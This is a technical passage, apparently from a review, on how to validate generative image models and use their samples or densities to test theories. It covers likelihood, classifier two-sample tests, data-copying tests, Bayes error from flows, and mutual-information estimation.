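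An error in which combinations of digits a model generates could ruin a measurement of shared information but hardly affect the likelihood. Suppose each image contains three digits, and the source uses 100 of the 1,000 possible combinations, chosen at random, equally often. The digits then have a total correlation of about 3 bits. A model that generated all 1,000 combinations equally often would have a total correlation of zero. If it were otherwise perfect, its average log-likelihood on real images would fall by only log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits per image.

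*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison with photographs of faces and clothing. The frequencies of visible attributes generally shifted only slightly between the training images and the samples. The shifts were larger for small diffusion models and for BigGAN, an adversarial network, than for large diffusion models with similar image-quality scores. The checkpoint with the best quality score did not always have the smallest shifts. Someone testing a theory about particular features should therefore count those features rather than rely on an overall score.

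### Why good samples and good likelihoods come apart

In both the digits example and the earlier mixture of a good model with 99% white noise, a large error in the samples lowers the likelihood by only a few bits per image. Theis and colleagues also consider a mixture that replaces the noise with imperceptibly altered training images. Its likelihood on held-out data is still close to the good model's, and 99% of its samples look real. This model would pass both a likelihood test and a visual inspection, although nearly all its samples are copies of training images.

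When a model is too simple to match its source, the training objective affects which errors the model makes. Theis and colleagues fitted a single round Gaussian to data from several clusters. Maximum likelihood spread the Gaussian over all the data, including regions with almost none. Minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to the training objective of adversarial networks, fitted one cluster well but missed the rest. The Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood would have the better likelihood but produce less plausible samples.

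Some researchers have tried to estimate likelihood from samples alone with the Parzen window estimate, which places a small Gaussian on each sample and scores held-out data under the resulting density. A higher score doesn't mean a closer match. Theis and colleagues found that samples from the true distribution of MNIST digits scored 243 nats, while samples from a simple model based on clustering scored 313.

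### Classifiers that compare real and generated samples

When the source distribution is unknown, an experimenter can still test whether its samples can be distinguished from the model's. Lopez-Paz and Oquab proposed using a classifier for this in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016). The experimenter mixes equal numbers of real and generated images, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on held-out images. If both sets come from the same distribution, the accuracy should be about 50%.

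*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) connects this test to densities. If c(x) is the probability that an ideal classifier gives to "real", then with equal numbers of each kind

c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = s(x) / p(x),

where s is the source density and p is the model's. The classifier estimates the ratio without needing either density, so the method also works for adversarial networks. It estimates the ratio reliably only where it has seen examples.

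In *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) applied the test to 70,000 photographs of faces and the same number of generated faces from each of three models trained on those photographs. The models were an adversarial network (StyleGAN2), a variational autoencoder (VD VAE) and a latent diffusion model. To check whether the classifiers were only detecting fine artefacts, Rafi and colleagues also shrank the 256 × 256 images and trained new classifiers on the smaller versions. The table gives the accuracy of the best of three kinds of classifier.

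| Generated faces from | 64 × 64 | 16 × 16 | 4 × 4 | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 99.8% | 86.2% | 58.4% | 52.6% |
| VD VAE | 98.9% | 91.9% | 69.3% | 57.0% |
| Latent diffusion | 99.5% | 73.7% | 58.1% | 54.7% |

Even 16 × 16 thumbnails differed clearly, as did the positions of 68 facial landmarks, from which classifiers were right 75% to 78% of the time. Rafi and colleagues treat accuracies between 50% and 55% as close to chance. But they tested on about 28,000 images, so sampling noise would move an accuracy of 50% by only about 0.3 percentage points, and even the small difference in a single averaged pixel seems real.

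These face models date from 2020 to 2022, and newer ones may do better. Rafi and colleagues also compared ImageNet photographs with images from popular text-to-image systems and found accuracies of 69% to 81% at 4 × 4 pixels. This comparison is less relevant to stand-ins, because those systems were not designed to reproduce ImageNet's distribution. Any version of the test can also pick up differences in how the two sets of files were resized or compressed.

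A model can fail this test even when its density error is small. A classifier could identify the white-noise mixture with 99.5% accuracy, although the mixture's log-likelihood is at most 6.64 bits per image worse than the good model's. An accuracy of 99.8% on both real and generated images implies only that the KL divergence is at least 9 bits, which is tiny for an image with almost 200,000 colour values. The actual divergence could be far larger, but it can't be estimated from an accuracy near 100%.

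Passing the classifier test would not prove a match either, because a different classifier might have found a difference. A model that returned slightly altered copies of real images could also pass. Neither set of samples would normally include an input to which the model wrongly assigns a probability of one in a million, such as the sequence of 100 heads in the earlier coin example.

### Tests for copied training data

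*A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) tests for copying by comparing the training images, n held-out images and m generated images.

1. Measure the distance from each held-out or generated image to its nearest training image.
2. Compare every generated image with every held-out image, and let U be the number of pairs in which the generated one is farther from the training set.
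3. Compute Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12).

If the model matches the source, Z should be near zero. A strongly negative value means generated images are closer to the training set than real ones are. A model can copy in one region and fit poorly in another, so Meehan and colleagues also divide the images into clusters and test each one. For an autoencoder trained on MNIST, Z was −8.54 in one cluster and +3.30 in another.

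Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, show that this test can indicate copying by a model that has never seen the training data. Their source was a standard Gaussian in ten dimensions, and their model was a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.7. The model's samples cluster near the centre and so lie closer to every real point, which gave a Z of −9.8.

An alternative test uses the fact that, if a model had no access to the training set, its samples can't resemble the training images more than held-out images from the same source, except by chance. The experimenter can use any measure of how much more the samples resemble the training images than an equal number of held-out images, and recomputes it after each of B random shuffles of the "training" and "held-out" labels. If k of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + k)/(1 + B). If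 the experimenter chose the held-out images by a random split, the chance of a false alarm is at most the chosen significance level. For the narrow Gaussian, the p-value was 0.91.

Majhi and Bagchi tried the tests on 29 image generators whose copies they could count directly. They set aside one borderline case, leaving four generators that copied heavily and 24 that copied almost nothing. Every test detected the four heavy copiers. On the other 24 generators, the test of Meehan and colleagues raised 10 alarms, and a shuffled test based on which set contained each sample's nearest neighbour raised seven. A shuffled test that counted only near-duplicates raised none, and it still detected as few as 10 copies planted among 500 samples.

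A small diffusion model copied its training images far less when the training set was larger. Of 500 samples, 483 were copies after training on 100 CIFAR-10 images, and 103 were copies after training on 500. With 1,000 training images, one run produced two copies and another produced six. With 2,000 or more, there were none.

The seven alarms from the nearest-neighbour test may be useful for judging a stand-in. Majhi and Bagchi regard them as correct signs that a model depends on its particular training images, even if it doesn't copy them. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) found a phase of training in which the loss on held-out data keeps falling while samples move unusually close to the training data. They studied the cause on artificial hierarchical data with known scores. The model learned coarse structure first, and this depended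 little on individual examples, but the finer details depended on them more and more. An experimenter who stops training at the lowest held-out loss could therefore still have a model whose fine detail is biased towards its training images, and a test that looks only for near-duplicates might not detect this bias.

All these tests require access to the training images, and the shuffled test's guarantee also requires a random split. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, Majhi and Bagchi had no such split and used matched control images instead. At an expected false-discovery rate of 5%, they confirmed copying for 36 of 61 images that earlier work had identified as memorised. Passing a test also gives little evidence about the rest of the density. The narrow Gaussian passes the shuffled test, but the source diverges from it by 2.4 bits.

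### Agreement between models trained on separate data

Guth and colleagues checked their densities by training two networks on separate halves of the data. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) had earlier compared samples from such pairs of networks in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They removed near-duplicates from a set of celebrity faces at 80 × 80 pixels, trained the networks on non-overlapping subsets, and started both samplers from the same noise.

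When two networks were trained on 1 to 100 images each, they reproduced images from their own subsets. With 1,000 images each, they generated distorted versions of training images. With 100,000, they usually generated almost the same new face from the same noise, though in one example they generated two different faces.

The learned density therefore depended very little on which 100,000 faces each network saw. Whether it was correct is a separate question, which Kadkhodaie and colleagues express through a bound on the divergence:

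KL(s‖p) ≤ ∫ [MSE(f, σ²) − MSE(f*, σ²)] σ⁻³ dσ.

Here f is the trained denoiser, f* is the best possible one, and MSE is the mean squared error at noise level σ. For photographs, nobody knows the error of f*, so nobody can compute the bound. Agreement therefore doesn't rule out the shared bias that Guth and colleagues warned about. Similarly, two straight lines fitted to separate halves of a large sample from a curve will nearly coincide, but both will miss the curve.

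Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for this shared bias by training networks on artificial images for which they knew roughly how well the best denoiser would do. On images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, the networks improved at close to the best possible rate as the noise decreased. They did worse on images of a single disc, which vary in only five ways: two for position, one for size and two for brightness. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would keep only these five kinds of variation, but the network also kept some wavy patterns along the disc's edge and across the background. It fell further short of the ideal as the noise decreased.

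In another test, the pixels of every face were scrambled in the same way. An ideal denoiser could unscramble the image, clean it and scramble it again, so it would do as well as on ordinary faces. The trained network did much worse. Its design is biased towards images in which neighbouring pixels are related. Two networks with this bias could agree closely on scrambled faces and both be wrong.

Agreement between learned models would be more convincing if their architectures differed. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports the finding that convolutional diffusion networks favour wavy patterns and reports that a transformer-based one does not appear to. If a convolutional network and a transformer, trained on separate data, gave the same density, a preference for such patterns would be less likely to explain the agreement. The two networks could still share other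 biases from the training objective or the optimizer.

### Which test supports which use

The table shows what support a good result on each test gives to each of the three uses of a stand-in. In the last column, "both" means the source and the model.

| Test | Averages over real data | Samples | Density away from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood on held-out data | Strong for comparing models; gives only an upper limit on entropy | Weak | None |
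| Training on a known source | Exact error, but only for that source | Strong for that source, if the test includes samples | Exact error at the inputs scored, but only for that source |
| Designed datasets | None | Good for the chosen features and similar data | None |
| Classifier two-sample test | Weak | Strong, except for copying and differences the classifier misses | None |
| Test for copied training data | None | Rules out detectable copying only | None |
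| Agreement between separately trained models | Shows little dependence on the training sample; a shared bias can remain | Same as for averages | Weak; disagreement reveals an error, but agreement can reflect a shared bias |

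## Theory tests run on samples from a generative model

Some experimenters test a theory on samples from a generative model instead of real data. The model can produce unlimited new samples, and because the experimenter built it, some facts about its distribution are certain. What the results show about real data depends on the kind of claim the theory makes.

Some theories claim that every distribution meeting certain conditions has a certain property. If a model's distribution meets the conditions but lacks the property, the theory is false, even if the model's samples look little like photographs. For instance, the earlier example of three coins refutes the claim that zero mutual information in every pair implies zero total correlation. Finding the property in one model's distribution doesn't prove the theory, because another distribution might meet the conditions and lack the property.

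Other theories claim that real photographs have a certain structure. A generative model with that structure shows only that such a distribution can exist. To learn about photographs, the experimenter needs separate evidence that the result also holds for real data.

### Gaussian equivalence

Mathematical theories of learning often assume that the values in an input are independent random numbers, which is false for images. In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) instead used a generator that turns a vector c of independent Gaussian values into an image x. A "teacher" network computes the label from c, and a small "student" network learns to predict the label from x.

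If the student and teacher each have two hidden units, the student's output depends on the image only through two weighted sums of its pixels, and the teacher's output depends on c only through two weighted sums of its values. The student's average error therefore depends on the joint distribution of these four sums, not on the full distribution of the image's 3,072 colour values. Gaussian equivalence is the claim that the four sums become jointly Gaussian as the dimensions grow. If this holds, the generator affects the error only through the covariances among pixels and between pixels and the values in c.

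Goldt and colleagues proved this for one-layer generators under explicit conditions and conjectured it for deep ones. To test the conjecture, they used adversarial networks and flows trained on CIFAR images. They estimated the covariances from samples and used them to calculate how the student's error should change during training. The predictions matched the error in actual training runs.

A clear mismatch would have counted against the conjecture even if the generated images looked nothing like CIFAR-10. However, the conjecture requires only "some weak correlation property" and describes a limit of infinite size, so a defender could attribute a mismatch to the generator lacking that property or to the experiment's finite size. The results also may not transfer to real photographs, which don't come with a vector c or a teacher's label. A real label such as "frog" need not be a simple function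 of any such vector.

### Estimators of dimension

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, wanted to know in how many independent ways photographs vary. Their estimator uses distances between neighbouring images. If T_j(x) is the distance from image x to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at x is

m(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) Σ log (T_k(x)/T_j(x)) ]⁻¹,

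where j runs from 1 to k−1. The volume around a point grows faster with radius in higher dimensions, so the nearest neighbours lie at more similar distances and the estimate is larger. Averaged over ImageNet, the method gave a dimension between 26 and 43, depending on k, although each image has 150,528 values.

They checked the estimator using BigGAN, which turns 128 random numbers into an image. They fixed most of those numbers at zero, so the images could not vary in more ways than there were free numbers. The table gives estimates from 10,000 generated images of one dog breed.

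| Free numbers (maximum dimension) | Estimate, k = 3 | Estimate, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 11.8 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 31.3 |

An estimate of 11.8 must be too high for images with at most 8 dimensions. Low estimates are harder to interpret because BigGAN gives only an upper limit on the images' dimension. With 128 free numbers, an estimate may be low because the images vary in only about 30 noticeable ways, or because the estimator needs more samples.

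A test with noise suggests that the estimator can greatly underestimate dimension. When Pope and colleagues added noise with 512 independent dimensions to CIFAR-10 images, the estimates for k from 3 to 5 ranged from 31 to 43, close to those for unaltered ImageNet. With 2,560 dimensions of noise, the highest estimate was 197. The researchers had expected some underestimation, partly because the images' own variation can drown out the noise. The estimates rose steadily as they added noise, so the method is more trustworthy for ranking datasets by dimension than for measuring it. ImageNet's true dimension could be much higher than 43.

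An experiment on BigGAN samples could not have tested whether photographs are low-dimensional, because the samples have at most 128 dimensions whatever ImageNet is like. A flow trained on the same photographs would give the opposite answer, because it is an invertible function of a Gaussian, so its samples have as many dimensions as an image has colour values.

Pope and colleagues also tested the claim that the number of training images a classifier needs depends on the images' intrinsic dimension and not on their number of pixels. With generated images of two dog breeds, a classifier needed more examples when more of BigGAN's inputs were allowed to vary, but enlarging the images made little difference. They then repeated the dimension test on real images, using pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Datasets with higher estimated dimension mostly needed more examples,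 with some exceptions when there were few examples. This is evidence that the result for generated images also holds for real ones, although these datasets differ in many ways besides dimension.

### Images with a known best classifier

The lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a source is called its *Bayes error*. Calculating it requires the exact distribution of images and labels, which nobody has for photographs. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, calculated it for flows instead. In their flows, each class has its own Gaussian, all with the same covariance Σ, and one invertible function turns samples from any of them into images. Invertible functions lose no information about the class, so the images have the same Bayes error as the Gaussians. For two equally common classes with means μ₁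 and μ₂, it is

1 − Φ(½ ‖Σ^(−1/2)(μ₁ − μ₂)‖),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With more classes, the calculation needs numerical integration.

This let them create synthetic datasets of known difficulty. Multiplying the Gaussians' standard deviations by a "temperature" above 1 makes the classes overlap more, and a temperature below 1 separates them. They trained a strong classifier on 60,000 synthetic images of clothing. Its error was close to the Bayes error at temperatures below 0.5 but well above it at temperatures above 1. This refutes the claim that such a classifier always gets close to the optimum with that much data, even without evidence about real clothing.

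Theisen and colleagues also used the flows to estimate how difficult the real datasets are, which does require results to transfer from the flows to the real data. They describe the lack of an obvious way to check these estimates as a major limitation, but their results contain a partial check. Except by chance, a classifier's error on new real images cannot be lower than the Bayes error of the real distribution. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 had a Bayes error of 2.46%, which implies that even the best classifier would make about 246 mistakes on the 10,000 real test images. A published classifier made 30, an error of 0.3%.

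Published classifiers also had lower error than the flows' supposed minimum on five of the other ten datasets, though by much smaller margins that could partly be due to chance. The flows were better at ranking datasets by difficulty, and their order for the six datasets with the lowest loss matched the order of the published classifiers' errors.

Held-out likelihood could hardly have revealed the CIFAR-10 error. A label with ten possible values carries at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of information about an image. If a model described the images perfectly but ignored their labels, its average log-likelihood given the label would be at most 3.3 bits per image below the best possible, or about 0.001 bits per dimension. Yet on samples from that model, even the best classifier could only guess among the ten classes, and would be wrong 90% of the time.

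### Unlimited new images

Researchers usually train a network on the same images many times. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) compared this "Real World" with an "Ideal World" in which every training step uses new images. A network's Real World test error equals its Ideal World test error after the same number of steps, plus the gap between the two. They claimed that this gap is small in realistic image classification, at least until the Real World network has fitted about 99% of its training images. If they are right, a convolutional network generalises better than a fully connected one largely because it would learn faster if every image were new.

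Matching 100 passes over 50,000 images requires 5 million fresh images in the Ideal World, far more than CIFAR-10 contains. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore drew 6 million samples from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. They measured each network's *soft error*, which is one minus the probability it gives to the correct label. For 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures, the soft errors in the Real and Ideal Worlds were often within 3 percentage points of each other.

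To see how closely the synthetic images resembled the real ones, the researchers trained some networks on 50,000 real images and others on 50,000 synthetic ones, then tested every network on both kinds.

| Network | Trained on | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| ResNet18 | Synthetic images | 11.0% | 10.6% |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 9.1% |
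| WideResNet | Synthetic images | 8.8% | 9.7% |

Networks trained on synthetic images made more than twice as many mistakes on real images as networks trained on CIFAR-10. Even on synthetic images, the networks trained on CIFAR-10 did slightly better. The synthetic images are therefore a poor guide to error rates on CIFAR-10. But the theory concerns the gap between two networks whose data come from the same distribution, and that gap could carry over to CIFAR-10 even if the error rates do not.

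In a second experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues measured the gap using 155,000 real photographs of hunting dogs and birds from ImageNet. One network trained on 10,000 of them for 120 passes. Its Ideal World counterpart trained on the full set for fewer than eight passes, with random cropping and flipping to make repeated images look different. The gap was again small. This is better evidence of transfer than the table, although dogs and birds are easy to tell apart and the larger set was only about 15 times the size of the smaller one.

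Nakkiran and colleagues do not claim that the gap is always small. It was larger with little training data or without random cropping and flipping, and they constructed a counterexample, a linear regression problem with 20 training examples, in which it was large. The two worlds also differed greatly in test loss even when their soft errors were close, so the result depends on the measure of error.

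### How much information generated samples contain

The diffusion model was trained on 50,000 images and then generated 6 million. Particle physicists have debated how useful such extra samples are, because they would like to replace slow simulations of particle collisions with generative models.

Matchev, Roman and Shyamsundar (2021), in *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics*, argue that the extra samples add no information about the physics. Let θ be an unknown quantity, such as the mass of the top quark. The simulator uses θ to produce the training data, the generator learns from those data, and the new samples come from the generator. At no later step does information about θ enter, so

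I(θ; generated data) ≤ I(θ; training data).

If the training data fit a mass of 173 GeV about as well as 175 GeV (GeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass), even a billion samples from a perfectly trained generator won't resolve the ambiguity. Matchev and colleagues demonstrated this with a Gaussian whose mean and width they estimated from 100 true events. The error in the mean stayed near 0.1, as it was with the original 100 events, however many new events they drew from the fitted Gaussian.

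Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2020) disagree in *GANplifying Event Samples*. They argue that a network's architecture favours smooth functions, and that this assumption adds information to the training data. They trained an adversarial network on 100 points from a distribution with two peaks, then divided the line into intervals of equal true probability and compared the share of points in each. By this measure, 10,000 generated points were as accurate as 150 to 500 true ones, with the largest gain for the narrowest intervals. With 500 training points on a five-dimensional shell, the generated sample was as accurate as a true sample almost four times the size of the training set.

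An example in *Forecasting Generative Amplification* (Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two results are compatible. It also fits a Gaussian, but with a known width, and estimates the fraction of events between 0 and 0.5. Counting the events in that interval gives an estimate with a variance of about 0.154/n for n events. Estimating the mean from the same events and calculating the fraction from the fitted Gaussian reduces the variance to about 0.002/n. For estimating this fraction, unlimited samples from the fit are therefore as good as about 70n true events, although they add no information about the mean.

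The gain comes from knowing that the distribution is a Gaussian of a certain width, which simple counting ignores. Anyone could use the same knowledge to analyse the original events directly. Matchev and colleagues accept that generated data can improve an analysis that wastes information, but argue that the improvement is of little use unless physicists can predict its size without knowing the true distribution. Their objection doesn't apply to generators that also learn from outside data.

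Bahl and colleagues developed ways to make that prediction. One method estimates the error from limited training data by measuring how much separately trained networks disagree. In simulated collisions that produce pairs of top quarks, they trained on about 500,000 events and checked the predictions against 8 million others. Judged over all features of the events, unlimited samples from the two best generators were equivalent to only about a tenth of the training set, and samples from an ordinary transformer to about a hundredth. In one high-energy range with few events, the best generator's samples were equivalent to about twice the training events there. In simpler artificial data, the generators did worse than the training set in the extreme tail.

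The value of the extra samples therefore depends on whether the network's assumptions are right. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) calls such a gain a core assumption of fast simulation, because without it the training data would be more precise than any number of generated events. *Generative Amplification with Surrogate Monte Carlo* (2026) justifies assuming smoothness in certain collision calculations on the physical grounds that they contain no structure finer than peaks of a known width. Photographs have no comparable limit, since a whisker or a distant wire can be one pixel wide.

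The *bootstrap* estimates how much a result would vary by recomputing it on many artificial datasets of the original size. In *Generative modeling for the bootstrap*, Tran, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove that a generative model can supply these datasets and still give valid confidence intervals, provided the learned distribution converges to the source distribution as the training data grow. For one common class of estimates, they also assume that the possible inputs form a convex set. For photographs, this would mean that any blend of two possible photographs is also a possible photograph, which seems doubtful for an ordinary photo collection.

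### Which errors matter

The reversed likelihood ranking does little direct harm to these experiments because they use only images that the model generates. A model can give house numbers a high density and still almost never generate them, as the earlier calculation for Glow showed. If the diffusion model behaves at all similarly, 6 million samples will contain none. Once an experimenter takes a flow as the true distribution, its density is correct by definition.

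Theisen and colleagues come closer to the problem when they change the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, samples lie about half as far from their class's centre as usual, in a region that the original flow almost never reaches. The Bayes error is still exact, but the training data provide little assurance that these images resemble real ones.

A generator's failure to produce rare cases is a more serious problem, and language models give rare sequences too little probability. Suppose a tenth of real images belong to 10,000 rare types, each with a probability of one in 100,000. A training set of 50,000 real images misses most of these types, and the missed types make up about 6% of new real images. Suppose a generator then reproduces only the types in that training set, each as often as it appeared there. A training set of 50,000 images drawn from the generator would miss types that make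 up only about 2.7% of the generator's output.

New samples from the generator are therefore less novel than new real samples, so the gap that Nakkiran and colleagues measured could be too small. The difference in this example, about 3 percentage points, is as large as the gaps they often found between their two worlds. Their experiment with real dogs and birds avoids this error.

Labels from another model can make a task easier or harder than the real one. If the label on each synthetic CIFAR image is the classifier's top prediction, the classifier itself predicts the labels perfectly. Real photographs can be ambiguous, and people may label similar ones differently. When labels are ambiguous, Nakkiran and colleagues expect the gap in ordinary error to persist even with unlimited data, which is one reason they measured soft error. The classifier may also be less accurate on generated images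 than on the real ones used to test it. Its mistakes and the generator's both affect the error rates in the table, which doesn't show how much each contributes.

A generator's architecture can also influence a test's result, as BigGAN's 128 inputs do by limiting the dimension of its images. The diffusion model behind the synthetic CIFAR images is a convolutional network, so its images may have regularities that other convolutional networks learn easily. That could exaggerate the advantage of convolutional classifiers over fully connected ones in both of the worlds that Nakkiran and colleagues compared. Repeating the comparison on samples from a transformer-based generator, with people labelling some of the images, would help show how much the generator's architecture and the source of the labels affect the result.

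## Measuring entropy and mutual information with learned densities

A theory can also predict an amount of information, such as the number of bits that one half of an image carries about the other. Testing such a prediction usually requires evaluating a learned density as well as drawing samples. Most of these measurements evaluate the density only on real data, so they are not affected if the model assigns high density to unfamiliar inputs. But even a small modelling error on real data can be larger than the amount of information the theory predicts.

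### Entropy from held-out data

The average negative log-likelihood of held-out data, or log-loss, exceeds the source's entropy by KL(s‖p), where s is the source and p is the model. Sampling noise in this upper bound is easy to control. If a model's loss on any input lies between 0 and F, McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, show that with probability at least 1 − δ the average over N held-out examples is within

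F √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

of its true value. For example, mixing 1% uniform noise into a model of CIFAR-10 caps its loss at about 24,600 bits per image. With 10,000 test images and 99% confidence, the average is then within 400 bits, or 0.13 bits per dimension, whatever the source is. The actual error is usually much smaller, because losses on real images vary far less than the cap allows.

Held-out data give no matching lower bound on entropy. A large lower bound would prove that no future model could predict the data much better.

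### Mutual information as a difference between two losses

Since I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), an experimenter can train one model of x alone and another of x given y, then subtract their losses on real pairs:

Î = E[−log p(x)] − E[−log p(x|y)] = I(X;Y) + KL(s(x)‖p(x)) − E_y KL(s(x|y)‖p(x|y)).

Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, but the difference between the two losses is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information. The estimate is too high if the model of x alone fits worse, and too low if the conditional model does.

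CIFAR-10 images can carry at most 3.3 bits of information about their ten-way label. Suppose an experimenter estimates this information using two models whose divergences differ by 0.01 bits per dimension. Over 3,072 dimensions, that difference adds up to an error of 31 bits, more than nine times the largest possible value. An estimate accurate to within 0.1 bits would require the two divergences to match to about 0.00003 bits per dimension.

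The same error matters less when the mutual information is larger. McAllester and Stratos estimated 120 bits of mutual information between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. When they shuffled the pairs, so that the true value was close to zero, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. An error of that size hardly affects the result for the articles, but it would be most of the 3.3 bits that a ten-way label can carry.

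Taking all the densities from one joint model helps because it keeps them consistent. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, point out that separately trained densities are usually inconsistent, because summing the joint density over y does not give the separate model of x. With consistent densities, the error is at most the joint model's divergence from the source, although for images this limit could still be thousands of bits.

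The improvement is much greater for a label. If p(x) = Σ p(y) p(x|y) and the label frequencies p(y) are correct, the estimate equals the label's entropy minus the log-loss of the classifier that the model implies, so it cannot exceed the true mutual information except through sampling noise. However, the sum uses the density at mismatched pairs that the source rarely produces, such as a photograph of a frog with the label "truck". If the model assigns too much density to these pairs, the estimate will be too low.

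An ordinary classifier gives the same kind of lower bound without any density over images, because a label's entropy is small and easy to measure. This doesn't work for the two halves of a photograph, which both have large, unknown entropies.

### Why no method can guarantee a large value

McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on any method whose estimate, for every possible distribution, is no greater than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. Given N ≥ 50 samples from any distribution, the estimate is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%. This limit is 38 bits for 50,000 images, and a thousand times as many images would raise it to only 58 bits.

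The mutual information of two discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either, so the proof needs only to show that entropy has such a limit:

1. Start with a source that has a huge number of rare values. Keep its kN² most common values, where k is a constant, and spread the remaining probability evenly over another kN² values.
2. The new source has at most 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²).
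3. A sample of N values will very rarely contain any of the rarer values twice under either source. The pattern of repeats therefore looks the same.
4. A method that must be right about the new source cannot return more than ln(2kN²) for the original one either.

The theorem limits only what a method can guarantee, so the difference of two losses, which comes with no guarantee, can still be accurate. In a test on 128-dimensional Gaussians with a true mutual information of 106.3 nats, it gave 104.2 nats. Contrastive predictive coding, which estimates mutual information from how well a network picks out the true partner of x from a batch, gave 4.85 nats. Its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which in this test was ln 128 ≈ 4.85.

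An experimenter can also avoid this limit by making assumptions about the source. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, for example, their mutual information depends only on their correlations, which take far fewer samples to estimate. Assuming that a variable has few possible values also rules out the proof's construction, but then the variable's entropy must be small. Neither assumption is realistic for two halves of a photograph.

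### Tests with known answers

Applying an invertible function to x and another to y leaves their mutual information unchanged. In *Beyond Normal*, Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) used this fact to build 40 test problems from Gaussian and long-tailed Student distributions. They tested methods based on nearest neighbours, methods that assume a Gaussian, and neural estimators, which train a network to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones. The network's output estimates the ratio s(x,y)/[s(x)s(y)], and the average logarithm of this ratio over real pairs is the mutual information.

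Most methods did well on the Gaussian problems, which earlier evaluations had relied on. Problems in which only a few of many dimensions interacted were harder. With 25 dimensions on each side and two interacting pairs, a popular nearest-neighbour method recovered about 10% of the mutual information. Long tails also made estimation harder, and shortening them with an invertible function only partly helped.

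Estimates of mutual information can depend on the choice of coordinates, even though the true value does not. Neural estimators were accurate up to about 5 nats on a three-dimensional Gaussian problem, but became inaccurate at 2 nats after Czyż and colleagues twisted the data into a spiral.

*On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles* (2023) extends this set of problems. On one sparse 25-dimensional Gaussian whose true mutual information is 1.02 nats, one estimator gave 1.08 and the other five gave 0.18 to 0.79. Performance on Gaussians doesn't predict performance on images. In *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024), every estimator became inaccurate on Gaussian data with 16 independent sources of information, while some remained accurate on images and text.

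### Estimates from diffusion models

Franzese, Bounoua and Michiardi (2023), in *MINDE*, estimate mutual information from the scores that diffusion models learn. Suppose the same noising process gradually turns two distributions a and b into nearly the same Gaussian. If a_t and b_t are the noisy distributions at time t, and g(t) is the strength of the noise, then

KL(a‖b) ≈ ∫ ½ g²(t) E_{a_t} ‖∇log a_t(x) − ∇log b_t(x)‖² dt.

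To estimate mutual information, the method compares the distribution of x given y with the distribution of x alone. One network can learn the scores of both distributions if training sometimes hides y from it. The method then averages the squared difference between the two scores over noisy versions of real data, the same kind of data the network was trained on.

If the two learned scores are wrong by the same amount at a point, the errors cancel. Using a single network makes this more likely, so the method could avoid much of the 31-bit problem. But errors that don't cancel can make the estimate too high or too low. When x and y are independent, the true scores are equal and the integrand is a square, so any remaining error raises the estimate above its true value of zero.

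Franzese and colleagues trained MINDE on 100,000 samples for each of the 40 problems from Czyż and colleagues. The best version came within 0.1 nats of the true value on 35 of them, compared with 24 for MINE, a neural estimator. MINDE also passed three consistency tests on MNIST digits. For example, revealing more rows of an image should increase the information about the whole image, and two independent images should have twice the information of one. These tests check only ratios and ordering, so an estimator that always returned double the true value would pass them all.

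Foresti and colleagues used real images to build tests with known answers. One method pairs images of the same class. If the two images share nothing but their class, and the class can always be determined from either image, their mutual information equals the entropy of the class label. Another method makes the brightness of two images depend on each other by a known amount. The table gives the errors, in nats, of MINE and of the version of MINDE that conditions on one variable.

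| Data | True value | MINE error | MINDE error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST pixels, independent classes | 0 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| MNIST pixels, same class | 2.3 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| MNIST pixels, related brightness | 5 | 2.30 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 learned features, same class | 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 512 learned features, same class | 2.3 | 0.02 | Failed (numerical instability) |

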